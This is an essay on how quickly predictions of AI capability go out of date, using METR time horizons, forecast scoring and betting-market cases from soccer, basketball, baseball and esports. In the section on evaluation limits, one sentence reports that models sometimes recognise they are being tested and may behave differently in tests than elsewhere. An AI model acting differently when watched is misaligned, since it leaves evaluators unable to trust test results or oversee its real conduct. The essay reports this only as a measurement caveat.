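# How quickly expert predictions of AI behavior go out of date, and when to re-evaluate them

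## What a prediction of AI behavior depends on

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems rely on expert judgments of what those systems can do and how they will behave. An expert usually bases such a judgment on a particular model, with particular tools, in a particular setting, and other people keep using the judgment after one of these has changed. These changes come quickly. In late 2025, four leading companies released major new models within 25 days (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*). A judgment's shelf life is how long it stays accurate enough for the decision based on it.

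In January 2026, an expert could reasonably have judged that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could not finish a day-long software task unaided. The judgment seemed safe because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put the model's time horizon at about five hours, less than a working day. A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI agent completes with a given success rate, here 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR times skilled professionals on most of the tasks and estimates the human time for the rest. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

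Nearly every word of the prediction adds a condition, though. "This model" means one version, after one round of post-training (training that follows the main run and shapes a model's skills and behavior).

The claim that a model "cannot" do a task is less definite than it sounds. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and varied on the rest. Whether a model can do a task also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out its best performance, and on the computing budget for each attempt, usually counted in tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes. METR tunes its setup on a small set of practice tasks before the real test and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens, while an expert who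 pastes the task into a chat window once does neither.

"Day-long software task" describes a narrow set of tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, a program can check most of the answers, and the "day" is how long the work would take a new hire or contractor who has never seen the project. The horizon also depends heavily on the type of task. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

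"Unaided" covers both the scaffold and the deployment setting. The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The deployment setting is who uses the system, and with what tools, permissions, number of copies and oversight. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, "under human direction". Two months later, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Both statements can be true, because the September one allows for a person steering the work and covers only well-defined tasks.

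Good test results may not carry over to ordinary work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the group's standard for employees. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses a further problem with predicting conduct, which is that models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, so their behavior in tests may be a poor guide to their behavior elsewhere.

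*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) suggests checking whether two claims match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period before inferring one from the other. Moving from "Opus 4.5 failed these test tasks in January" to "AI agents cannot replace our contractors in December" changes all five.

### Claims that age at different speeds

The January judgment was about one fixed system. Such a judgment does not go out of date as long as the model, the scaffold and the budget stay the same, but it can become impossible to check. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available (METR, 2026).

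Few readers interpret the claim that narrowly. Most take it to mean "AI cannot yet do a day's work in software", which is a claim about the best system available, so any new release can make it false. This one held for a few weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on February 5, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave its horizon as roughly 12 hours. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The raw count is stronger evidence, because the model solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in mid-January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March 5 she expected more than 100 hours.

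METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a work week, although most of the human completion times in the new task set were estimates.

The prediction "Companies will not hand day-long software tasks to AI this year" is about what people will do. It depends on prices, law, trust and habit, and a new model may not affect it. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues treat capability, deployment and social change as separate stages. They cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The wording of a question can shift such answers by ten to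 fifteen years, so adoption need not explain the whole 69-year gap, but wording alone cannot explain it.

Papers often test particular models and then draw conclusions about "AI" in general. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined more than 18,000 papers that tested language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts did this. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test, which readers need to work out how old the result is. Gringras and Salahshoor also caution that a result from an older model may still hold for newer ones, since a newer model might fail the same test.

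### Three ways to be wrong later

Suppose that in December someone finds the January judgment to be false. There are three possible reasons, and they call for different repairs.

The system may have changed since the prediction was made, because a company retrained the model or a customer put the same model into a new scaffold. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the scaffold while keeping the base model fixed. Behavior changed, and by different amounts in different models. The remedy is to rerun the old test on the changed system.

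A prediction can also go out of date because a better model has been released. The old system is still as weak as predicted, but people no longer need to use it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives an example from tasks that a model must do without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had forecast that time horizons on such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra, also from 2026, was 15 to 40 minutes. In cases like this, the prediction can be updated by testing the newer model.

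The remaining possibility is that the judgment was wrong from the start because the first test was too weak. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which models had much larger token budgets than testers usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt added about 12 percentage points on average, though the test used only 12 problems and the margin of error was nearly as large as the gain. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, nearly doubling a budget of 16 million tokens added 0.3 points. So a model that fails a mathematics problem at the usual budget may only have run out of tokens, whereas the software score was already close to the highest that extra tokens alone could produce. Letting the models submit repeatedly, however, raised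 the software score by about 14 points over their first submissions.

A test can also become too weak even if nobody changes it. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the study stopped improving early as the budget grew, while the later ones generally kept improving. Testing a 2026 model with a budget that was generous for a 2025 model may therefore miss a good part of what the newer model can do.

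A prediction also depends on the analysis behind it, which can contain errors. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its horizon estimates, which changed published figures even though the models had not changed. METR (2026) also said that noise in the human task times might be inflating the 50% horizons of leading models. It estimated that correcting for this could reduce those horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

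This distinction affects when to re-evaluate a prediction. A retrained model or a new release can trigger a re-evaluation regardless of the schedule. No such event marks when a weak test misleads people, so someone has to go back and check.

### What a stale forecast costs

A prediction that an AI "cannot" do something is harder to score than a probability, because a single success refutes it. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 20% of the tasks that a forecaster gives a 20% chance of success should succeed. The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over forecasts, so lower is better. A forecast of a 20% chance of success scores 0.04 if the agent fails and 0.64 if it succeeds.

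Let *p* be the stated probability and *q* the true rate. The event happens with probability *q* and costs (1 − *p*)²; otherwise it costs *p*². The expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term on the right comes from chance in the events themselves, so no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability.

Suppose agents used to finish a certain kind of task 20% of the time, and after an update they finish it 60% of the time. A forecaster who hasn't noticed the change still says 20%, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 + (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40. An up-to-date forecaster, who says 60%, can expect 0.24, so the outdated forecast makes the expected score 0.16 worse. Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would score 0.25, considerably better than the outdated expert.

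The expert's score has to be compared with an up-to-date forecaster's, not with the expert's own earlier score. Before the update, the expert's expected score was 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. It has since risen by 0.24, but 0.08 of that rise is because a 60% event is harder to predict than a 20% one.

Because the penalty is squared, small drifts add little to it. A forecast that is off by 10 points adds 0.01, a sixteenth of what a forecast off by 40 points adds. Small drifts are also very hard to detect. In the example, it takes about 24 outcomes before the expected gap between the stale and the fresh forecaster is twice its standard error. If the stale forecaster had said 50% instead of 20%, it would take nearly 400. An impactful change, which leaves an old prediction method usable but noticeably less accurate, is therefore hard to catch. The method still produces plausible forecasts, and the evidence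 against them arrives one outcome at a time.

### Why betting markets are a useful comparison

AI forecasting rarely has 400 outcomes to study, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Sports betting has many more outcomes. *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias* (Whelan, 2026) uses data from 221,738 soccer matches in eleven European countries. Many changes in sport also have known dates, such as the announcement of a new rule or an injury to a star player, so anyone can compare the odds and results before and after. Bookmakers who keep outdated odds can expect to lose money to bettors who notice, though how fast odds actually move is a separate question.

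Bookmakers' odds are also good forecasts. They explained about 12% of the variation in match outcomes, while team ratings that Whelan built from past results explained about 9%. Adding the ratings to the odds barely improved the prediction.

To use odds this way, one has to convert them into probabilities. Suppose a bookmaker posts a total of 220.5 points for a basketball game, and people bet on whether the combined score will be over or under it. The decimal odds (the payout per dollar staked, including the stake) are 1.80 for over and 2.10 for under. Their inverses are 1 / 1.80 = 0.556 and 1 / 2.10 = 0.476, which add up to 1.032. The probabilities should add up to 1, and the excess comes from the bookmaker's margin. Dividing each inverse by 1.032 removes the excess and gives implied probabilities of 53.8% for over and 46.2% for under. The margin is 1 − 1 / 1.032, or about 3% of the money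 staked.

This calculation assumes that bookmakers spread the margin evenly over the bets, which they often do not. Whelan found that in soccer and tennis, bets on unlikely winners lose more money per dollar than bets on favorites, so the calculation overestimates outsiders' chances. If the overall margin is 5% but the margin on an outsider is 15%, a true chance of 5% comes out as 5% × 0.95 / 0.85, or 5.6%. With two nearly even options, such as over and under, the margins should be similar and the distortion small. Whelan found no such bias in bets on the winning team in American professional basketball and baseball, where he thinks bookmakers compete harder on price.

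## How betting markets adjust to announced changes

Odds adjust fastest to kinds of news that bookmakers have seen many times. When a soccer team scores, everyone watching knows at once, and thousands of earlier matches show how often a team with that lead wins. Fischer and Haucap (2021), in *COVID-19, Home Advantage in Professional Soccer, and Betting Market Efficiency*, review the research on betting during matches. Surprising goals move the odds. After less surprising goals, the odds tend to move too little at first, then become more accurate over the next few minutes. One study they review found brief chances to make a riskless profit after goals.

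Injuries to star players are familiar too, though a few games cannot show whether bookmakers have adjusted for them properly. In March 2022, Gorganews' *Over/Under trends every NBA bettor must be aware of* linked four straight Cleveland Cavaliers games going over the total to the absence of Jarrett Allen, who had a fractured thumb. Bookmakers may have underrated the loss of a good defender, but the run could also have been chance. Four overs in a row happen by chance one time in sixteen, so about two of the league's 30 teams should be on such a run at any moment.

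Economists call a betting market efficient if the odds already reflect all public information, so that nobody can make better predictions by also considering, say, the venue. Angelini, De Angelis and Singleton say the evidence that betting markets meet this standard is mixed. An announced change of an unfamiliar kind is a hard test of efficiency because hardly anyone knows how large the change will be, even though everyone knows its date.

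### Soccer in empty stadiums

The Covid-19 pandemic stopped European soccer in March 2020. Germany's top division, the Bundesliga, resumed without spectators on May 16, and the other big leagues followed some weeks later. Home teams normally win more often than visitors, partly because the crowd supports them and may influence the referee, and partly because visitors have to travel and know the ground less well. Few earlier matches had been played without a crowd, so there was little evidence of how much the home advantage would shrink.

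Deutscher, Winkelmann and Ötting (2020), in *Bookmakers’ mispricing of the disappeared home advantage in the German Bundesliga*, compared average odds from at least 30 bookmakers with the results of the 83 Bundesliga matches played without spectators in the 2019–20 season. Home teams won 32.5% of these matches, down from 43.1% earlier in the season, while away teams won 44.6%, up from 35.0%. The odds still implied that home teams were more likely to win, by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Betting the same amount on every away team would have made a 14.7% profit, while doing so on every home team would have lost 33.8%. Bookmakers also kept their margins no wider than before, although one might expect them to widen margins when they know a forecast is unreliable.

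The profit on away teams is weak evidence. Of the 83 bets, 37 won, and if all the winning bets had paid the same, the standard error of the return would be about 14 percentage points, nearly as large as the return itself. The loss on home teams is harder to attribute to luck, because it is almost three standard errors worse than the loss of about 5% that the bookmakers' margin would normally cause. Backing every away team had also become profitable before the crowds left, returning 5.5% earlier that season after losing money in the previous five seasons.

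Deutscher and colleagues also tested whether bookmakers corrected their odds as the weeks passed and found no significant change, but their test was poorly suited to detecting one. After a correction, home bets would win more often relative to the odds and away bets less often. Their statistical model fits a single weekly trend to both kinds of bet, so the two changes would largely cancel out.

Two later studies covered more matches. *Are Sports Betting Markets Semi-Strong Efficient?* (Meier, Flepp and Franck, 2021) found that both bookmakers and betting exchanges, where customers bet against each other, overestimated home teams in the top European leagues at first. A strategy that exploited the error made money for more than a month. The Bundesliga accounted for most of the effect.

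Fischer and Haucap followed Germany's top two divisions through the whole next season, which gave them 776 matches with few or no spectators. In their data, Bundesliga bookmakers did lower their estimates of home teams' chances, by about 2 percentage points, while the share of home wins had fallen by 12. On the first matchday, the odds overstated the chance of a home win by 16.5 percentage points. This error shrank by about 0.7 points per matchday and disappeared after about 23 matchdays.

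The error shrank because results came back toward the odds, which had barely moved. Fischer and Haucap attribute the change in results to players getting used to empty stadiums. Bettors who expected the spring's pattern to continue would have lost money. By Fischer and Haucap's figures, backing every away team returned 16.2% at the end of the 2019–20 season and lost 15.7% over the next one.

Home teams in the second division won slightly more often than before, even though its stadiums were empty in the same weeks as the Bundesliga's. This is hard to explain if crowds simply help the home team. Bookmakers had lowered home teams' chances there too, so this time they underestimated home teams instead of overestimating them, and betting on every home team made a profit of 11.7%. Fischer and Haucap suggest that Bundesliga players were used to bigger crowds and therefore missed them more. They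 found that home advantage came back more slowly at clubs with higher attendance, although the result is only weakly significant.

The odds in those weeks may have reflected what bettors believed rather than what bookmakers expected. A bookmaker may have known that home teams would do worse than usual and kept the old odds anyway, because most customers still believed in home advantage. If so, the bookmaker's own forecast could have been more accurate than the odds.

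### The case that bookmakers were right

Hegarty and Whelan (2022), in *The Wisdom of No Crowds*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied all 4,338 matches in the top divisions of Germany, Italy, England and Spain over three seasons, of which 1,862 had few or no spectators. For each match they compared the actual goal difference with the Asian handicap, a bet in which the bookmaker gives the weaker team a head start in goals. With a handicap of 1.5 goals, for example, a bet on the favorite wins only if the team wins by at least two. Since bookmakers set the handicap so that both sides of the bet are about equally likely to win, it shows the goal difference they expect.

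Hegarty and Whelan then ran the same regression on goal differences and on handicaps, controlling for league and team strength. Before the pandemic, playing at home was worth about a quarter of a goal. Without crowds, the advantage fell by 0.128 goals, with a standard error of 0.050. Bookmakers had priced in a fall of 0.153 goals. The two figures differ by half a standard error, so there is no sign that bookmakers were wrong. But even with 1,862 matches, the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.23, so a priced-in fall of 0.05 or 0.20 goals would also have been consistent with the results.

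To see how fast bookmakers reacted, Hegarty and Whelan repeated the estimates after every 40 matches without crowds. In the first 40, bookmakers had already cut the home team's advantage by about 0.10 goals. After 80 matches, and again after 120, the results implied a fall of more than 0.5 goals, enough to give visitors a bigger advantage than home teams had before the pandemic. But the fall implied by bookmakers stayed between 0.10 and 0.16 goals for the whole period, and the estimate from results gradually moved back to match it.

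Bookmakers had decent reasons to leave their odds unchanged. The sample was small, and most of the strange results came from one league. A complete reversal of home advantage was also hard to believe, because visiting teams still had to travel and play on an unfamiliar ground.

Bookmakers adjusted imperfectly. Odds on who would win moved less than the handicaps over the first 40 matches and caught up only by the 80th. Bookmakers took longer to adjust in England, where home teams at first seemed to do better without crowds. In Italy, the results eventually showed almost no fall in home advantage, but bookmakers kept pricing in a fall, apparently because they were pooling evidence from all the leagues.

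Hegarty and Whelan also tested, on seven successively larger samples, whether knowing the venue helped predict results better than the odds alone. In two of the samples, which ended after 40 and 940 matches without crowds, bookmakers overrated home teams by a statistically significant amount. When Hegarty and Whelan left out the Bundesliga, none of the samples showed this. Bookmakers also seem to have anticipated the drop in home advantage in basketball, where home teams' share of wins fell from about 61% to 56% after arenas closed.

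### How the same matches support both readings

All 83 matches that Deutscher and colleagues studied are among Hegarty and Whelan's 1,862, and make up less than 5% of them. The studies report largely the same results for that spring but differ on how bookmakers should have interpreted them. If home advantage in Germany really collapsed for a while and then recovered, bookmakers missed the collapse, and their mistake doesn't show in the average over the longer period. If the underlying fall was about 0.13 goals all along, the spring was an odd run of results and bookmakers were right to ignore it. The long-run average can't show which explanation is correct, because it would be about the same under both.

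The order of the results is slight evidence against a lasting collapse in home advantage. According to Hegarty and Whelan, home teams won only 11 of the first 54 Bundesliga matches without crowds. They won 27 of the 83 in the Deutscher sample, so they must have won 16 of the remaining 29. That is 55%, a higher share than before the pandemic, though home teams usually do somewhat better at the end of a season. A lasting collapse should not have vanished within weeks, and Fischer and Haucap estimate that the recovery took until well into the next season.

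Still, luck alone is an unlikely explanation for 11 home wins in 54 matches. If about a quarter of matches end in draws, the odds gave home teams roughly a 41% chance of winning on average, which implies about 22 wins. The standard deviation is between 3 and 4, so 11 is about three standard deviations short. That gap somewhat overstates the evidence against luck, because Hegarty and Whelan picked out those six rounds after seeing how unusual they were. Something probably did go wrong for Bundesliga home teams in those weeks, but it did not last. A forecaster who decided in June that home advantage had disappeared would have made worse predictions over the following year than one who had not adjusted the odds.

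### How far to move on early results

The bookmakers' problem in June 2020 was how much weight to give a surprising result from a small sample. A standard method averages the earlier estimate and the new one, and gives more weight to whichever is more precise. Let *m* be the fall in home advantage that a bookmaker expected and *s* the standard deviation of that belief. Let *x* be the fall in the new results and *e* its standard error. If both uncertainties are bell-shaped, the updated estimate is

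*m* + *w*(*x* − *m*), where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

The weight *w* is the share of the surprise that the bookmaker should accept.

Here *x* is about 0.5 goals after 80 matches. Hegarty and Whelan's published standard error of 0.050 is for the full sample of 1,862 matches without crowds and 2,476 with them. The standard error of a difference between two averages is proportional to √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of matches in the two groups. This root is 0.031 for the full sample. It was 0.114, or 3.7 times as large, when only 80 matches had been played without crowds, so *e* was roughly 0.19 goals.

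Suppose, as an illustration, that the bookmaker had expected a fall of 0.12 goals with a standard deviation of 0.08. Then *w* = 0.0064 / (0.0064 + 0.0361) = 0.15, and the updated estimate is 0.12 + 0.15 × 0.38, or about 0.18 goals. Results that seemed to show that visitors had an advantage should have moved this bookmaker's estimate by 0.06 goals. The new results would get as much weight as the earlier belief only after about 500 matches.

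The answer depends heavily on the bookmaker's initial confidence, and the published evidence did not justify much. Hegarty and Whelan cite a study of 160 European matches played without spectators before the pandemic, usually because a club was being punished for its fans' behavior. Home advantage in those matches fell by 0.11 goals, with a standard error of 0.15. A bookmaker who relied on that study alone would have had *w* = 0.38 and moved to an estimated fall of about 0.26 goals, twice what the full sample eventually showed. To react as little as they did, bookmakers needed some further reason to rule out a large effect, such as the home advantages that do not depend on a crowd.

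The bell shape of the belief also matters because it gives a total collapse almost no chance. Suppose the bookmaker in the first example had allowed a 10% chance that home advantage would collapse, falling by 0.5 goals. The results after 80 matches were about six times as likely under a collapse as under the ordinary belief, so the chance of a collapse would have risen to about 40% and the overall estimate to about 0.3 goals. That would have been an overreaction for soccer. Someone judging a new AI model should probably allow for a large change, because new models sometimes differ sharply from earlier ones, as the jump in time horizons in early 2026 showed.

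### Rule changes in basketball

Early results were a better guide in basketball. FanSided's *Freedom of movement and stoppage of play* (2018) describes two changes the National Basketball Association (NBA) made before the 2018–19 season. A team that rebounded its own missed shot now had 14 seconds to shoot again, down from 24, and referees were to be stricter with defenders who impeded an opponent's movement. Analysts had studied the likely effects of the shot-clock rule extensively before the season. After 354 games, CelticsLife's *The impact of NBA Evolution* (2018) put the increase in scoring at about 10 points a game.

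Bookmakers underestimated how much the 2018-19 NBA rule changes would raise scoring. Moore, in *Impacts of the 2018-19 NBA Rule Changes on Scoring*, found significant returns from betting on overs early in the season, after which the market became generally efficient. Linna, Moore and Paul (2014) found much the same in American college football, where a new clock rule lowered scoring in 2006. Bookmakers again underestimated the change, and betting on unders was profitable.

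For the 2021–22 season, the NBA told referees to stop rewarding shooters who drew fouls with unnatural moves, such as jumping sideways into a defender or kicking out a leg. CBS Sports' *Patrick Mahomes can fix the Chiefs' season tonight against the Giants* reported that most early-season betting totals were between 220 and 235 points, in line with previous years, so bookmakers had apparently allowed little for the new rule. Scoring then fell from 112.1 points per team in the previous season to 107.4, or from about 224 to 215 per game. Through October 31, about two weeks into the season, games had finished under the total 59 times and over it 34 times.

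By then bookmakers had already lowered their totals. The nine games on November 1 had an average total of 216.3. Three weeks later, a bookmaker told the Las Vegas Review-Journal (*NBA unders a moneymaker for bettors this season*) that totals averaged around 215, about 10 points lower than he had expected early in the season. So most of the correction happened within two weeks.

Bookmakers could move quickly here because scoring had fallen by more than 9 points, over four times the standard error. That error is about 2 points for an average of 93 games, on the rough assumption that the combined score varies by about 20 points from game to game. In the soccer example, the surprise was only twice the standard error, and it came mostly from one league.

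By November 21, unders had 148 wins, 102 losses and 3 ties. A bettor typically risks $110 to win $100, so must win 110 / 210, or 52.4%, of bets to break even. Unders had won 59.2%, excluding ties, and betting $110 on every one would have made $3,580. The forecasting error was still small, since giving each under a 50% chance when the true rate was 59% would have added less than 0.01 to a forecaster's expected Brier score.

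A running record like this mixes old errors with current ones, but subtracting each published count from the next separates them. The earliest count is from FanSided's *What We Learned as NBA Bettors in the First Week*, and the latest, which runs through the 22nd week of the season, is from Gorganews.

| Period, 2021–22 season | Unders won | Unders lost | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 29 | 20 | 59% |
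| Rest of October | 30 | 14 | 68% |
| November 1–21 | 89 | 68 | 57% |
| November 22 to the 22nd week | 378 | 430 | 47% |

The advantage was already shrinking in November. Unders won 57% of games that month, with a standard error of 4 points, so it is uncertain whether they were still a good bet. Around December 1, 8count's *Five key trends that are shaping the 2021-22 NBA season* reported that unders had won 56.4% of 314 games and that odds had been slow to adjust. But unders had won slightly less than half of the roughly 60 games played from November 22 on, so the advantage had gone even though the season-long record still favored them.

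From November 22 onward, bets on the over won 53.2% of the time, enough for a profit of under 2%. Bookmakers may have lowered totals too far, or scoring may have risen again before they caught up. The difference from 50% is less than two standard errors, so it may also be due to chance.

The rule explains only part of the original drop. Teams were taking 1.9 fewer free throws per game, and players make about 78% of them, so TSN's *Calling bank keeping an eye on threes and free throws* calculated that 3.2 of the 4.7 points each team had lost must have had other causes. Shooting was also worse. Some players blamed a new ball, while 8count thought that shooting had been unusually good the previous season. A forecaster who predicted only the foul rule's effect, even exactly, would still have set totals too high. An announcement gives forecasters a date and a reason to re-evaluate, but unannounced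 changes can happen at the same time.

The rule's effect did not last either. Gorganews reported that the crackdown had eased and that free throws had increased steadily over the season. Before the All-Star break in February, games averaged 218.4 points and final posted totals averaged 218.7. After it, scoring rose to 228.2 and totals to 226.9. TSN's *Setting The Pick* (2022) also suggested that star players were spending more time on court because so many teams still had a chance of reaching the playoffs. Bookmakers kept up well this time. In the first two weeks after the break, bets on totals split almost evenly, 50 to 54 with 2 ties. A forecaster who correctly noticed in November that games were averaging about 214 points, and didn't check again, would have been about 14 points too low by March.

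## Unannounced changes, game patches and the limits of the comparison

In the spring of 2002, American bookmakers set odds on Colorado Rockies games without being told that the club had changed how it stored its baseballs. The Rockies play in Denver, a mile above sea level, where the ball flies farther through the thin air. *Humidor a big help for pitchers in Colorado* (Stapleton, 2007) reports that games at their stadium, Coors Field, averaged 13.4 runs in 2001. A Rockies employee noticed that the dry air had shrunk his leather boots and wondered whether it did the same to the leather-covered balls. It did, and in 2002 the club began storing them in a humidor, a room with controlled temperature and humidity. According to Voice Media Group's *Balls to the Wall*, the club kept the room secret from the start of the season until the news came out in May.

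*Tracking baseball betting angles* (Tuley, 2002) reports that bookmakers had long posted totals of 13 to 14 runs at Coors Field. That April they mostly kept the total at 13½, going lower when a top pitcher was visiting. Through May 23, scoring was down by about 5 runs a game, and bets on the under had won 18 times, lost 7 times and tied once. By then bookmakers had gradually lowered their totals to about 9½.

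### What the results showed on their own

The Rockies played 16 home games by May 2 and another ten from May 13 to 23, according to Back to Baseball's *2002 Colorado Rockies Schedule and Results*. Tuley reports that unders went 7–3 in those ten games, so they must have gone 11–4 with a tie in the first 16. The 11–4 record is weak evidence of a change. If overs and unders are equally likely, there is about a 6% chance that at least 11 of 15 games go under, so about two of the league's 30 stadiums should have had such a run by chance.

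The scores were much better evidence, because a record of unders counts a game that falls short of the total by one run the same as a game that falls short by eight. Voice Media Group reported that scoring in the first 16 home games was down by more than six runs a game. If the combined score varies by about 5.5 runs from game to game (a rough assumption), the average of 16 games has a standard error of 1.4 runs. *MLB bettors show amazing grasp of obvious* (Tuley, 2002) reported in April that scoring was down 10% across the league, which would account for about 1.3 runs of the fall at Coors Field. The remaining 5 runs or so are more than three standard errors. A bettor who tracked scores could have concluded by early May that something in Denver had changed.

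The scores couldn't show how long the change would last, because good pitching, weak opponents or cold weather could all have lowered scoring for a few weeks. Bets that a run of overs or unders will continue usually don't make money. *Testing Market Efficiency In The Major League Baseball Over-Under Betting Market* tested a streak-based strategy on the 1996 to 2000 seasons and found that it was profitable only in 1997, when the league introduced games between American and National League teams and reorganized its divisions. One profitable year in five could be luck, but it fits the idea that streaks are informative mainly after something has changed.

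### What knowing the cause added

Once bettors heard about the humidor, they had a physical reason to expect low scores to continue. The weighting formula used above for soccer shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a bettor who hasn't heard of the humidor expects no change at Coors Field, with a standard deviation of 1 run, because stadiums rarely change much. After a fall of 5 runs with a standard error of 1.4, *w* = 1 / (1 + 1.96) = 0.34, and the bettor should expect a lasting fall of 1.7 runs. If learning about the humidor makes a large change more believable and raises the standard deviation to 3 runs, *w* = 9 / (9 + 1.96) = 0.82, and the expected fall becomes 4.1 runs.

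Scoring rose again, so the better-informed bettor would have made the worse forecast. Baseball Prospectus (2002) put the average at 11.74 runs per home game by July 11, after a recent burst of scoring. The Rockies had played 47 home games by then, so the 21 games after May 23 must have averaged roughly 14 to 16 runs, depending on which earlier seasons Tuley used to measure the five-run fall. Tuley had predicted in May that totals would eventually drop far enough to make overs attractive again, but at 9½ they were already low enough.

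Scoring over the whole 2002 season was only slightly lower than in 2001. The Los Angeles Times' *Extreme Makeover for Rockies* reported that games at Coors Field averaged between 12 and 15 runs in each of its first ten seasons, which include 2002, so the average fell by at most about 1.4 runs from 2001. The stadium's run factor, which compares scoring there with scoring in the Rockies' away games, fell from 1.458 to 1.440, according to figures in Baseball Prospectus (2006).

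Experts who knew about the humidor still disagreed about its effect. During the 2002 season, an article in Baseball Prospectus (2002) credited it with cutting five runs a game and making Coors Field only slightly better than average for hitters. A year later, Zaidins, Chambers and Page (2003), in *Into Thin Air*, compared the full 2002 season with the seven before it and concluded that the humidor had "little if any effect". Measurements of fly balls suggest an effect between these two estimates. In data published by Baseball Prospectus, the average fly ball at Coors Field traveled about 338 feet in the two seasons before the humidor and 334 feet in 2002.

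Robert Adair, a Yale physicist who wrote a book on baseball, doubted even the direction of the effect. He told Voice Media Group that the humidity would deaden the balls a little, but the room's 90-degree heat would more than make up for it. According to the league's account, *Why baseballs are stored differently at Coors* (2020), the room has been at 70 degrees since 2002, so Adair may have had the wrong temperature.

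A much bigger fall came in 2006, when the run factor dropped to 0.973. Everyone knew about the humidor by then, but Baseball Prospectus relayed a report that the club had started leaving balls in it for longer. The Rockies credited their young pitchers, who had also improved in away games. So bettors who knew about the humidor could still miss a change in how the club used it. Paul, Weinbach and Weinbach (2014), in *The Impact of Atmospheric Conditions on the Baseball Totals Market*, found that bookmakers' totals in the 2012 season still did not fully account for air density, which anyone can measure before a game.

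### Games with new rules every month

Esports, or video games played professionally, change far more often than baseball. In Dota 2 and League of Legends, two of the most popular, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls a character with its own abilities. The publishers release patches, software updates that can add characters, alter abilities or rewrite rules. Goldin, who directs data science at Bayes Esports, which supplies data and odds to bookmakers, says to expect at least one patch a month in both games.

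*Beyond the Meta* (Pedrassoli Chitayat, Block and colleagues, 2023) classifies these changes by their effect on a prediction model. After a breaking change, the model can't produce any results until someone rebuilds it. An impactful change only makes the model less accurate, and an unimpactful change makes no real difference.

Many models identify characters by number, with one input slot for each. If a game has four characters and the publisher adds a fifth, the model has no slot for it and can't process matches that include it. This is a breaking change, and whoever runs the model will notice at once. If the publisher instead turns a healer into an attacker, the slot stays the same and the model keeps making predictions based on how people used to play that character. Someone has to check those predictions against match results to find out whether the change made them less accurate.

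The same patch can break one model but not another. Pedrassoli Chitayat and colleagues sorted all the abilities in Dota 2 into 68 groups by their properties, then described each character by how many of its abilities were in each group. A new character is then a new combination of existing groups, so the model needs no extra slot for it.

To test this, they trained three neural networks on professional matches from five versions of the game and tested them on two later versions, one of which added a character and the other a new type of character. All three networks predicted each team's kills and were given the length of the match. One was given nothing else, one was also given the characters' numbers, and one was also given the ability groups. Accuracy was measured on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The network with ability groups scored 0.85 on unseen matches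 from the old versions, and 0.85 and 0.86 on the new ones. The other two scored 0.49 or 0.50 on all versions.

A model that describes characters by what they can do still worked after two substantial patches. But the experiment can't show how fast an ordinary model goes out of date, because the ordinary model did no better than chance from the start and so had no accuracy to lose. Pedrassoli Chitayat and colleagues had also reserved an empty slot for the new character, so the patch could not break the ordinary model as it normally would. Nobody could have used any of the networks to set odds before a match, because a match's length isn't known in advance.

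### One patch, many effects

*Heterogeneous Effects of Software Patches in a Multiplayer Online Battle Arena Game* (He, Burghardt and colleagues, 2021) measured how patches affected League of Legends players by comparing matches before and after each of 62 patches. It used 437,000 matches from mid-2014 to the end of 2016. Only two patches changed average kills per player by much, one by 0.5 a match and the other by just over 0.4.

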